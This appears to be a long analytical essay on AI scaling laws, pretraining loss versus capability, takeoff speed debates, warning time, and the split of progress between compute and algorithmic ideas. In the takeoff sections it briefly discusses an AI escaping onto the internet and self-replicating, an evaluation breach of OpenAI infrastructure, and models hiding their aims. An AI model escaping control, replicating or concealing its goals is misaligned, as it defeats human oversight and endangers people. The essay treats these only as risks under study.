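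Raschka found it fascinating how well the measure still tracks people's impressions of real-world performance, though it doesn't measure success at tasks. The two match only over the long run. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, points out that GPT-5.2 had about the same loss as GPT-4, which was almost three years older. OpenAI's models had become far more capable in that time. If the figures are right, almost all of that progress came from post-training, including the training that taught models to reason at length. The loss began to fall steeply only with GPT-5.3.

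The figures may not be entirely comparable over time. OpenAI changed its *tokenizer*, the software that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and may not have corrected for the change. This could matter because loss is an average per token. If a model gives a one-token word a probability of 0.25, the loss is 1.39. If another tokenizer cuts the word in two and the model gives each half a probability of 0.5, the loss is 0.69 per token, although the model is no better at predicting the word.

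*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) raised the same difficulty about comparing companies, since Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Several OpenAI employees replied that adjusting for this would not be hard. They are probably right, since a tester can divide the total error by the length of the text instead of the number of tokens. A harder problem is that OpenAI tested the models on a small amount of private code. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the curve was an artefact of the measurement. Newer models also train on more code, which could lower their loss on code more than on other text.

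### Equal loss and unequal ability

Jared Kaplan, who led OpenAI's work on scaling laws in 2020, is now chief science officer at Anthropic. On 4 December, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, in reply to Pachocki. He called loss "an excellent research tool" that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but saw several drawbacks to using it as a limit. The main one is that loss leaves out whatever a model gains from reinforcement learning.

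To show the size of this gap, Kaplan compared loss with Anthropic's capabilities index, the AECI. The AECI is adapted from Epoch AI's index, the ECI, which combines many benchmarks using a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of each test and the ability of each test-taker together. According to a page of notes titled *Epoch AI*, Anthropic added hundreds of benchmarks, most of them its own. Scores on the two indexes are therefore not directly comparable. The table gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models, as reported in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news article.

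| Model | Pretraining loss (approximate) | AECI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss to three decimal places, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher. The leading models gain about 16.6 points a year on Epoch's index, so if the two scales are roughly alike, o1's lead equals nearly a year of progress. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reasonably concludes that the gap opened after pretraining. OpenAI had trained o1 and o3 to write out long chains of reasoning before answering. Pachocki's post acknowledges that such reasoning doesn't reduce a model's perplexity, so an ability that depends on it can improve while the loss stays the same.

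GPT-4.5 is an even clearer case because it had a lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points less. Anthropic's models show a smaller mismatch: Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

Loss is still useful despite these pairs. Neither GPT-4.5 nor GPT-4o had o1's kind of reasoning training, and the one with the lower loss scored 10 points higher. The figures fit the view that loss predicts ability fairly well among models with similar post-training, and poorly when the post-training differs. That would also explain why Xia and Du found such a close relationship in earlier models.

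Vladimir Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, tried in November 2026 to measure how much progress loss misses. He studied 19 *open-weight* reasoning models, whose parameters anyone can download. They came out between January 2025 and July 2026 and had between 8 billion and 1 trillion parameters. Because he could run the pretrained versions himself, he could measure all of them on the same text and correct for their tokenizers. He then fitted the formula

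ECI score = a + b × loss + c × release date

in which a, b and c are constants. The last of them, c, gives the improvement each year among models with equal loss. It came to 6.9 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 4.8 to 9.0. Over the same period the best open-weight models gained 13.3 points a year. Ability at a fixed loss was therefore rising about 52 percent as fast as the frontier, with an interval from 35 to 75 percent.

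The formula accounted for 90 percent of the variation in scores between models. The results were similar whether Ivanov measured loss on code, web text or other material, which makes it less likely that OpenAI's choice of code distorted its results. But 19 models is a small sample, and restricting the analysis to one company's models could change the estimate considerably. Release date is also a proxy for all improvements outside pretraining, so the result doesn't show which ones were responsible.

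If the same holds for the leading commercial models, a limit on loss could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov was unsure it would hold, especially under a limit, which would give companies a strong reason to put more effort into post-training. Kaplan expected them to do that and warned that it "may be a more dangerous path". Companies could also raise a model's loss on purpose. In Ivanov's example, a model that never produces the letter Z gives it a probability of zero. The negative logarithm of zero is infinite, so one Z in the test text makes the loss infinite, however capable the model is.

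### Forecasting a dangerous ability

Yudkowsky wrote in response to OpenAI's graph that "not one soul upon the Earth predicted" which abilities would appear at which loss. This is fair to forecasters as a group, since nobody is known to have predicted, even for public text, the loss at which models would start to solve open mathematical problems. It is a little unfair to outsiders, who couldn't have made predictions about a private set of code. But Pachocki had the private figures and still could not name the abilities that would appear next.

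Gwern had made the same complaint in 2021, imagining a forecaster with a perfectly straight graph of falling prediction error. The forecaster can say what happens if the line continues, but not at what point a model could break into computers and escape onto the internet. Forecasters have since got better at short-range predictions, mostly by looking at something other than loss.

One way to predict an ability is to give small models extra training on a task they cannot yet do. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) found that this made the ability appear in weaker models than it otherwise would, and in still weaker models as the number of training examples grew. By extrapolating this trend to zero examples, the researchers could sometimes predict whether an ability would appear in a model trained with up to four times as much compute. This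 warning is useful but limited, since the increase in compute from GPT-2 to GPT-3 was far larger.

Forecasters can also extend trends in the test scores themselves. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) used release dates to predict how highly people would rate future models in head-to-head comparisons, and used those ratings to predict benchmark scores. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, it forecast scores at the start of 2026 of 54 percent for models with simple tools and 87 percent for models with the best available tools and instructions. The forecast did fairly well, as the best published scores at that time were about 80 percent.

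The gap between 54 and 87 percent makes it hard to tie an ability to a particular scale. Both figures are for models of the same date, and the difference comes from how much effort people put into getting good work out of them. A model that looks safe in a simple test may become dangerous once someone gives it better tools, even though its parameters and loss have not changed.

Nobody can therefore predict at what loss, or with how much compute, a given dangerous ability will appear. A developer can make a reasonable forecast for the next model if it already has a good test of the ability and its current models succeed at part of the task. Developers cannot use this method for abilities that no one has thought to test, and Pachocki warned that the abilities he expects next may be among them.

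## Whether smooth scaling means gradual progress and time to react

Nobody can say at what loss a dangerous ability will appear, but this would matter less if AI improved in small enough steps. People would then meet a weak form of each danger first and could prepare for a stronger one. The scaling laws seem to support this hope, since loss falls smoothly as compute grows, but a smooth loss curve helps only if danger also grows gradually over time and people can see it growing and act.

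### The case for gradual progress

Paul Christiano, who had described prosaic AGI two years earlier, set out the argument in his 2018 post "Takeoff Speeds". A *takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from being useful to far more capable than people. Christiano defined a slow takeoff by its effect on the economy. In the version of his test given in Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

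At its usual growth rate of about 3 percent a year, world output takes about 23 years to double. Doubling in four years means growing 19 percent a year, so even a slow takeoff would bring the fastest economic growth in history. It is slow only in the sense that AI would transform the world for several years before the most extreme stage.

Christiano reasoned that a worse version of something is easier to build, and that a slightly worse version of advanced AI would have almost as large an effect. Someone would therefore probably build the worse version first, and everybody would notice. He thought the best counterargument was the comparison with chimpanzees. Human and chimpanzee brains are fairly similar, yet only people do science, so a small change in design might bring an enormous change in ability. Christiano replied that evolution had not selected for scientific ability, so we shouldn't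 expect it to have produced apes that were moderately good at science. AI developers try to make every model as useful as they can, so he expected them to find the intermediate stages that evolution skipped. According to Astral Codex Ten, he still gave a fast takeoff about a one in three chance.

History gives the argument some support. AI Impacts, the group behind the black-box argument, searched for technologies that had suddenly leapt ahead of their trend. By 2020 it had found ten events that clearly brought more than a century of progress, at the previous rate, in a single step, and another 53 that were smaller or less certain. The large jumps included the first nuclear weapons and the first transatlantic telegraph cable. The researchers looked mainly at cases that somebody already suspected of being sudden, so the counts don't show how likely a jump is for a typical technology. They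 suggest that very large jumps are uncommon but possible. Christiano called nuclear weapons the biggest exception to his rule.

Competition is another reason to expect small steps. If several companies can use scaling laws to predict the gains from the next increase in compute, one company is unlikely to get far ahead. GPT-4 topped Epoch AI's capabilities index for about a year after its release in March 2023, but the second-longest lead, held by o1, lasted a little over three months. This is good evidence about released models, though a company could be further ahead with a model it hasn't released.

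### Yudkowsky's reply

Christiano and Yudkowsky debated the question at length in late 2021. Yudkowsky accepted that loss falls smoothly with compute but doubted that people could infer much from this about the events they care about. He suggested that someone who had plotted the growth of human ancestors' brains over a million years could not have used the plot to predict the date of the moon landing. He thought many underlying trends might stay smooth even as the world ended. To use them as a warning, he argued, people would need to know where on each trend line the important events fall, and they have no observations of other planets to learn this from.

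GPT-3 was a test case. One participant plotted progress on the Penn Treebank, a standard test of text prediction, and found that GPT-3 had arrived one or two years ahead of the trend, a tiny jump by the standards of AI Impacts. Gwern answered that a two-year gain on this measure meant nothing to anyone until they saw what GPT-3 could do. The first participant replied that loss does track some things people notice, since Google had found a nearly linear relationship between a chatbot's perplexity and how sensible and specific people judged its replies to be.

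Christiano wanted predictions and was happy to forecast benchmark scores, revenue or the jobs AI would do. He doubted that Yudkowsky could forecast any of them. Yudkowsky thought the important events were milestones that are hard to define even afterwards, which makes them hard to bet on.

Christiano and Yudkowsky did find one clear disagreement. Christiano gave an 8 percent chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025, and Yudkowsky gave it more than 16 percent. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. Since Yudkowsky had thought this at least twice as likely, the result should roughly double the odds a neutral observer gives to his view over Christiano's, which is real evidence but not enough to settle which view is right.

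### From smooth loss to smooth danger

The two sides were partly talking about different curves. People call at least four relationships smooth:

- loss against compute
- ability against compute
- ability against time
- danger against ability

The trend of loss falling as compute grows has by far the best evidence. Loss could still start to fall more slowly if developers run out of good text, but that would slow progress and leave people more time to react.

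Ability rises smoothly with compute mainly when it is averaged across many skills. If a danger depends on one particular skill, such as finding a certain kind of software flaw, a smooth average gives little assurance that the danger will grow gradually.

AI ability can jump suddenly even when everything follows the scaling laws. Suppose a developer buys enough chips to triple its available compute every year, but technical problems spoil its training runs for two years. Its next successful run can use nine times as much compute as the last successful one. The result fits the scaling law, but the developer's models have gone two years without improving and then improved all at once.

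Progress can also be smooth and still too fast to react to. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares it to Mount Everest, where the height changes only slightly from one millimetre to the next, but nobody would want to ski down. The post reviews a model by the researcher Tom Davidson, who predicted about three years between AI that can do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them. He predicted that significantly superhuman AI would follow within another year.

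There is the least evidence about how an AI's danger changes with its ability, and there is a simple reason to expect thresholds. Suppose an AI has escaped onto the internet, and each copy makes an average of 0.9 new copies before somebody deletes it. After 50 rounds, a thousand copies have dwindled to about five. If each copy makes 1.1 instead, the thousand become about 117,000. A slight improvement in the AI's ability to copy itself makes it spread instead of dying out. A nuclear chain reaction has the same kind of threshold, which is partly why the atomic bomb was such a large jump. Other dangers may not work like this. An AI that helps criminals write fraudulent emails, for example, probably does gradually more harm as it gets better.

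Yudkowsky's objection is strongest when applied to how danger changes with ability, and the scaling laws don't help answer it. Christiano's reply rests mainly on his expectation that when a dangerous AI appears, many people will already be using slightly weaker AI, including to defend themselves. In the copying example, better defenders would delete copies faster, so an escaped AI would need more ability to spread. Whether the number of copies grows depends on whether the AI or the defenders improve faster.

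### What the curves did from 2024 to 2026

A takeoff has not begun by Christiano's economic test. World output has come nowhere near doubling in the past four years, so a doubling in 2027 alone would count as a fast takeoff. But output may be a late sign of takeoff, because companies often need years to reorganise around a new technology, and their output can even fall at first. An AI could also become impossible to stop before many companies have put it to use.

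Several measures of AI ability have risen faster since 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data for four measures and tested how well each curve predicted the later data. Three of the measures had sped up: Epoch's index, an index of mathematics tests, and the *time horizon*, the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes in half its attempts. Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, described the data best. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast.

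The fourth measure, a set of unusual programming problems called WeirdML, showed no change of pace. It allows models only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. It also had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a change would be hard to detect. The three measures that sped up mostly test programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and reinforcement learning is easiest. Epoch AI warns that other abilities may not have sped up as much. Several steadily steepening curves also fitted nearly as well as the two lines, so the data could not distinguish a one-time increase in pace from a continuing acceleration.

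In November 2026, nostalgebraist argued in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that each company's progress had sped up in a single step, at a different time. In this account, the speed-up in 2024 that seemed industry-wide was really OpenAI's. Anthropic's models didn't start improving faster until late 2025, also by a factor of about two, so the best available models were not improving four times as fast as before. nostalgebraist suspected that both speed-ups came from large-scale training of models to reason, which Anthropic did later than OpenAI.

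Epoch AI's published scores fit the part about Anthropic. The company's score rose from 141.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to 149.6 with Claude Opus 4.5 in November, a rate of about 10 points a year. By June 2026 it had reached 161.0 with Claude Fable 5, a rate of about 21 points a year. Each score is uncertain by several points, so the doubling is approximate.

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests advanced models, reached a similar figure from inside Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, though the true factor could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. METR thought AI's help with research probably explained most of the increase. Whether this explanation or nostalgebraist's is right affects how much warning people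 can expect. After a one-off gain, progress would continue at a steady rate that people could plan around, but if AI speeds up the building of better AI, progress could accelerate again.

The shape of the data doesn't settle whether progress is gradual. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart and found that a jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by a line about 1.6 times as steep, also fit the data well. dprkay also suggested that such indexes may tend to produce straight lines because people design new tests in response to the latest models. And a straight line on the index corresponds to exponential growth in the time horizon, so the same progress can look steady on one graph and explosive on another.

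### The break in OpenAI's loss

The loss figures that OpenAI published in November 2026 show a sharper change. Cotra and Denain, with their METR colleague Tom Cunningham, fitted two straight lines to them. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities within a range of lower losses. Going from 0.76, where the groundbreaking mathematics began, to the middle of that range would take more than three years at the old rate and a little over five months at the new one.

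With only 13 models in the data, the steep line rests on a handful of points, and its slope could change a lot as more arrive. There are at least three explanations for the break, and more than one may be right:

- OpenAI caught up after a delay. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, notes that OpenAI had reportedly failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI could then have used the compute it had accumulated in several quick steps.
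- The pace of research itself increased, perhaps because AI had started to do more of the work. In that case the faster decline might continue or steepen.
- The measurement exaggerated the change. Toby Ord's worry was that OpenAI measured loss on code, and recent models train more heavily on code.

The delay is the simplest explanation, and gw treats it as the default, though not as certain. It is also a real example of how progress can follow the scaling laws and still jump suddenly. Ord's explanation is possible, but Ivanov's results on open-weight models are evidence against it, though only indirect, because they don't cover OpenAI's commercial models. OpenAI's change of tokenizer is a less likely cause, since it came with GPT-4o in 2024, long before the break.

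From 2024 to the end of 2025, the test scores of OpenAI's models rose faster than before, but anyone watching only the company's loss would have concluded that progress had nearly stopped. Many people said at the time that pretraining was hitting a wall. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* notes that, ironically, the faster trend in Epoch's index began just then.

### What warning time requires

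*Warning time* is the time between the first sign of danger that people could reasonably act on and the last moment when acting would help. Gradual progress can lengthen it, but noticing the sign, agreeing on what it means and carrying out a response all take time. If the warning time is three years, and people need one year to accept the sign and three more to put a law or safeguard in place, the response comes a year too late.

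Outsiders can react in time only if they can see the curve, and usually they can't. Kaplan acknowledges that AI companies rarely share loss figures. Pachocki says OpenAI hesitated to publish because doing so gives competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand". The public learned in late November of a break that had happened in February. If Davidson's three years are about right, a nine-month delay would use up a quarter of that time. OpenAI's graph also includes an internal model that the public could not use, so even people who test every released model learn of progress late.

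Independent inspection helps only in part. Anthropic gave METR much private data, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic did so out of concern that the information could help other developers move faster. That concern is reasonable, especially for people who want progress to slow down, but the redactions mean the public has to take METR's conclusions largely on trust.

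People also have to recognise the warning. In August 2026 Anthropic publicly reported that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), in the private version of the report Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

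A threshold of two is hard to use when the best outside estimate ranges from 1.3 to 3. A company can cross it without any single event making that obvious, and reasonable people can disagree for months about whether it has. Smooth progress makes this worse, because a sudden jump would be easy to notice.

Measurement is also getting harder. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, a tenfold increase in a year, and had reached up to 27 hours for public models. If that continued, time horizons would reach about a working month, or 167 hours, in less than ten months.

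In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that such figures greatly exaggerate what AI can do in real work. He compared the task length at which models succeed 80 percent of the time with records of how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. For the leading models of early September, the benchmark trend implied a task length of 26.7 hours, while OpenAI's records implied about 12 minutes, which is 133 times shorter.

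Naam is right that benchmarks favour tidy tasks with answers a computer can check. But an 80 percent success rate is a harsh standard for messy work. If more than a fifth of real requests fail because they are unclear or impossible, no model can reach it, however short the tasks are. Naam also had little data from Anthropic, which had released much less than OpenAI. A policymaker who asks how long a task AI can handle could therefore be told a day or 15 minutes, with some evidence for either answer.

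Finally, people who see and understand the scaling curve may still be unable to act on it by themselves. A joint statement from leading figures at several AI companies, including the chief executives of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence, warned that capabilities might accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control them. It said that society might need the option to gain time, and that each company and country faced intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

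### Has gradual progress given useful warning?

The best argument that smooth scaling has meant gradual progress and time to react starts from what people feared before GPT-3. If one team had built Yudkowsky's seed AI, it might have gone from harmless to unstoppable with no warning to anyone outside the team. Instead, the public has watched models improve over many releases, and has seen some of them misbehave while they were still weak enough to contain. On 19 July 2026, for example, OpenAI's infrastructure was breached during an evaluation called ExploitGym, and OpenAI published the case among its reports of misaligned AI.

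AI developers have also responded. Anthropic let METR examine private data, and its chief executive called on the industry to slow down. OpenAI and Anthropic published loss figures that could help their rivals. Don't Worry About the Vase reports that AI companies had also agreed to establish shared safety standards, in what Sam Altman calls the White House Accords. All this happened before any catastrophe, roughly as Christiano's view predicts, and much of it would have been hard to imagine in 2020.

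The first argument against having time to react is that the leading models improved faster while people were issuing the warnings. Pachocki's common limits were still a proposal in early December 2026. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that Pachocki expects breakthroughs in AI training algorithms as early as 2027, made partly by AI. That leaves little time to agree on limits and even less to test whether they work.

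Nearly every warning has also had a less alarming explanation. The break in the loss might reflect a delayed project, the break in the index might be a one-off gain, and benchmark results might be a poor guide to real work. Each of these explanations is reasonable, and some are probably right, but people who always wait to rule them out will lose the time the warnings gave them to react. People may also draw the wrong lesson from early incidents. If developers fix the misbehaviour they can see, a later model that hides its aims could look like an improvement.

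The evidence so far weighs against the claim that smooth scaling gives people time to react. Gradual progress has given people information and persuaded many of them that the danger is serious, which matters a lot. But it hasn't yet given them a way to slow development together, and by most measures they now have less time between model generations than in 2023.

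## How much of the progress since 2017 came from compute and how much from ideas

The conclusion that dangerous AI is near assumes that developers need no further scientific breakthrough. That assumption is more plausible if the progress since 2017, when Google researchers introduced the transformer, came more from larger training runs than from new ideas. Estimates of compute's share range from under a third to more than nine-tenths. Poor data explain part of that spread. The rest arises because it is unclear how to divide credit between compute and ideas, since many of the ideas improved results only once compute had grown, and researchers used compute to find them.

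### Splitting growth between compute and efficiency

Researchers usually measure an idea by the compute it saves. A method that gets the same result with a third of the compute has tripled efficiency. *Effective compute* combines the two factors:

effective compute = physical compute × efficiency

If physical compute grows by a factor of 4.5 each year and efficiency by a factor of 3, effective compute grows by a factor of 13.5. Because the factors multiply, researchers compare their logarithms, which add. The natural logarithm of 4.5 is 1.50 and that of 3 is 1.10, so physical compute accounts for 1.50 / 2.60, or 58 percent, of the growth.

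Recent estimates of yearly growth differ much more for efficiency than for compute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that training compute for the largest models grows about 5 times a year and efficiency 2 to 6 times. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) multiplies three yearly growth factors, 3 for efficiency and two others of 1.5 and 2.5. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho guesses that efficiency grows about 10 times a year once post-training is included, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. The table gives compute's share of progress under each estimate, assuming fivefold yearly growth in compute for Ho's figures.

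| Estimate | Compute, growth per year | Efficiency, growth per year | Compute's share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026*, low efficiency | 5× | 2× | 70% |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026*, high efficiency | 5× | 6× | 47% |
| *From AGI to ASI* | 3.75× | 3× | 55% |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 5× | 10× | 41% |
| Epoch AI, top of range | 5× | 50× | 29% |

The shares vary so much because nobody observes efficiency directly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the usual method to how economists measure technology. Economists take the growth in a country's output, subtract what extra workers and machines explain, and attribute the remainder to technology. AI researchers subtract what extra compute explains and attribute the remainder to algorithms. That remainder also includes better training data and any error in the compute figures,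 which outsiders often have to guess.

### The 2024 estimate

The best-known estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 that someone had tested on Wikipedia articles or the Penn Treebank. They then changed the Chinchilla formula so that a model's parameters (N) and training tokens (D) count for more the later the model appeared:

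effective N = N × e^(a × years)
effective D = D × e^(b × years)

The fitted values of a and b show how much improved methods had increased the effectiveness of each parameter and token. The compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every 8.4 months, a gain of 2.7 times a year, with a wide 95 percent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Ho and colleagues extrapolate that efficiency rose about 22,000 times between 2014 and 2023, while physical compute rose about a million times. On a logarithmic scale, compute accounts for 58 percent of the combined gain, the same share as in the invented example.

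They also used a second method to estimate how much each factor lowered perplexity. It starts from an older model's predicted perplexity, adds greater size, more data and better efficiency one at a time, and records each improvement. Since the results depend on the order, it averages them over every possible order. Scaling up models and data explained between 60 and 95 percent of the gains. Better efficiency accounted for about a third of the improvement between a 2012 network and a 2018 transformer, but only about 7 percent between that transformer and GPT-3.

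Ho has since sharply criticized the study. Its formula tracks improvements in methods only by a model's date, so it assumes that all labs are equally good at any given time, which he calls "clearly false" in the Epoch AI essay. He also cites Parker Whitfill's argument that efficiency may have grown up to nine times more slowly than the study estimated. No two models in the data directly showed a gain close to 22,000-fold. Labs also adopted new methods while increasing their budgets, so statistics alone can't easily separate their effects.

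### Gains that grow with scale

Experiments can separate the contributions of compute and ideas, at least for small models. For *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT removed individual improvements from a small transformer and measured how much more compute it needed. Most improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. They also compared the transformer with an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time. Together, the tested changes made training 7.9 times as efficient, less than the 21.7 times predicted by multiplying their separate gains. Adding estimates for untested improvements, such as better data, brought the total to about 76, far below 22,000.

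Their explanation is that the transformer's advantage grows with scale. The Baidu experiments of 2017 had suggested that a better design lowers the whole line of a scaling law without making it steeper, but here the transformer's line was steeper than the LSTM's. If the avoidable loss falls as C^−p for the old design and C^−q for the new one, where C is compute, the factor by which the new design saves compute is proportional to

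C^(q/p − 1)

So if q is 30 percent larger than p, every tenfold increase in compute doubles the saving. Gundlach's team measured a saving of about 8 times at one level of loss and 29 times at a lower one. Extending the lines to a typical 2023 budget of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP gave a saving of 352 times. Switching from OpenAI's 2020 scaling advice to Chinchilla's multiplied that by 3.7, and everything else multiplied it by about 2.6, for a total of 3,360. On a logarithmic scale, the factors of 352 and 3.7 account for 88 percent of the total.

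If this is right, the usual accounts credit ideas with some of the progress that came from compute. If developers had kept buying more chips after 2017 without a single new idea, their efficiency relative to the LSTM would still have risen every year. Gundlach's team gives a related example using *mixture-of-experts* transformers, which use only part of the network for each token. If developers keep training these models on more compute, the models' efficiency appears to grow by 63 percent a year relative to an LSTM but not at all relative to an ordinary transformer.

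The evidence is still thin. Ho points out that the LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the conclusion about 2023 extrapolates by about five orders of magnitude. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* overstates the result by calling it conclusive, but it does expose an assumption in other work that every efficiency gain is equally large at every scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which also estimated efficiency, acknowledges that its main method makes this assumption.

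Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts that gains from better algorithms grow with scale. He doubts that this distorts companies' figures much, since a company probably compares this year's methods with last year's and not with an LSTM. In his example, a company trains one model with 10²⁵ FLOP and the next with 3 × 10²⁵. The old methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the new model, so efficiency seems to have risen 3.3-fold. If the company had tried the new methods on the old budget, it might have found a 2.5-fold gain. The correction is modest, but the numbers are invented, and Davidson asks companies to publish real ones.

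### Better data, and cheaper models

Part of what researchers call algorithmic progress comes from better training data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, on combinations of model designs and public text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025. Switching from 2019 text to 2025 text was equivalent to using 12 times as much compute, and switching to the newer designs was equivalent to using 3.7 times as much. Making both changes was equivalent to about 15 times as much compute, or 1.57 times per year, well below the factor of 44 obtained by multiplying the two separate gains.

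The 2019 collection was much like GPT-2's training text. The 2025 collection was built using a program trained to predict which pages would most improve a model. A lab can keep doing this kind of careful engineering without any new insight into intelligence. The gain may be smaller for large models, which have the capacity to absorb mediocre text. Patel and Han also think that work on model design mattered mostly because it made enormous training runs possible, by keeping them stable and within the limits of memory. That contribution is counted as compute when progress is divided between compute and ideas.

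Some of the apparent savings in compute come partly from how researchers count it. In *distillation*, developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 percent of the larger model's abilities with 3 percent of its training compute, according to Epoch AI. Researchers normally count only the small model's compute, so this looks like more than a thirtyfold gain in efficiency, even though somebody had to train the large model first.

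*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) found that compute explained 80 to 90 percent of the performance of the leading models. It compared 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test. Methods shared across the industry became 7.5 times as efficient, or roughly 3.5 times a year, which is close to the 2024 estimate, but the training compute of the best model in the data rose almost 5,000 times.

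The figure of 5,000 is probably too high. The best early model in the data was Meta's Llama 70B, although the stronger GPT-4 was already out, and starting from GPT-4 would presumably show much less growth in compute. The result for weaker models is more reliable. Among major developers, the compute needed to reach a modest score fell by a factor of 50. So compute seems to have mattered most for reaching new abilities, while better methods mattered most for reducing the compute that existing abilities require. This would mean that the arrival of the first dangerous model depends more on compute, while how soon other people can copy it depends more on ideas.

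### Why finding ideas takes compute

Even with perfect data, the contributions of compute and ideas would be hard to separate, because researchers need compute to find out which ideas work. Ho quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." Gundlach's team warns of the opposite mistake, dropping an idea that would have worked in a larger run. A lab can avoid either mistake only by running large experiments.

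Suppose, in the first example, that freezing compute would also have slowed the search for ideas, so that efficiency grew 1.5 times a year instead of 3. Effective compute would then have grown 1.5 times a year instead of 13.5. On a logarithmic scale, the freeze would have removed 84 percent of the growth. Freezing ideas while compute still grew 4.5 times a year would have removed 42 percent. The two figures add up to more than 100 percent because some of the growth needed both compute and ideas. Two people may therefore agree on every fact but attribute 58 percent or 84 percent of the growth to compute, depending on whether they include its effect on the search for ideas.

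Nobody outside the labs knows what a freeze on compute would do to research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* now includes figures on how the company divides its compute, which should help outsiders estimate the effect. Labs have also been adding staff, by roughly 140 percent a year since ChatGPT's release, according to a figure cited in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026).

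AI may be reducing the compute labs need to find new ideas by helping them learn more from each experiment. *TasteVal* (2026) measures how well models choose experiments in AI research. Claude Opus 5.5 used its experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the human experts (confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), while GPT-4 was 0.03 times as efficient as the experts.

### Insight or engineering?

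The argument about breakthroughs also depends on what kind of ideas these were. A well-funded lab can expect to keep producing them if they were routine engineering, but not if they were rare insights.

The transformer is the best candidate for an insight. An LSTM carries forward a summary of the text so far, so it must process the text in order. A transformer lets each token draw directly on all the earlier ones, giving more weight to those that matter for the next prediction. During training it can work on every position in a text at once, which suits chips that do many calculations in parallel. Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer was worth about 7 times the compute, with an interval from 3 to 46, or nearly two years of ordinary progress. Gundlach's estimate of 352 times is much higher, even though it assumes a smaller training budget (about 10²² FLOP against 10²⁵). It extrapolates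 from small experiments that compared transformers with a basic LSTM, while Ho's team compared them with all the other designs in their data. On either estimate, the insight was mainly about how to use hardware well, not how a mind works.

The Chinchilla result on compute-optimal training was closer to a correction of earlier advice than to a new idea. Ho and colleagues estimate that it reduced the compute needed for the largest models of the day by a factor of 2 to 4. Finding it took measurement and a large budget, and any lab with enough chips could probably have found it.

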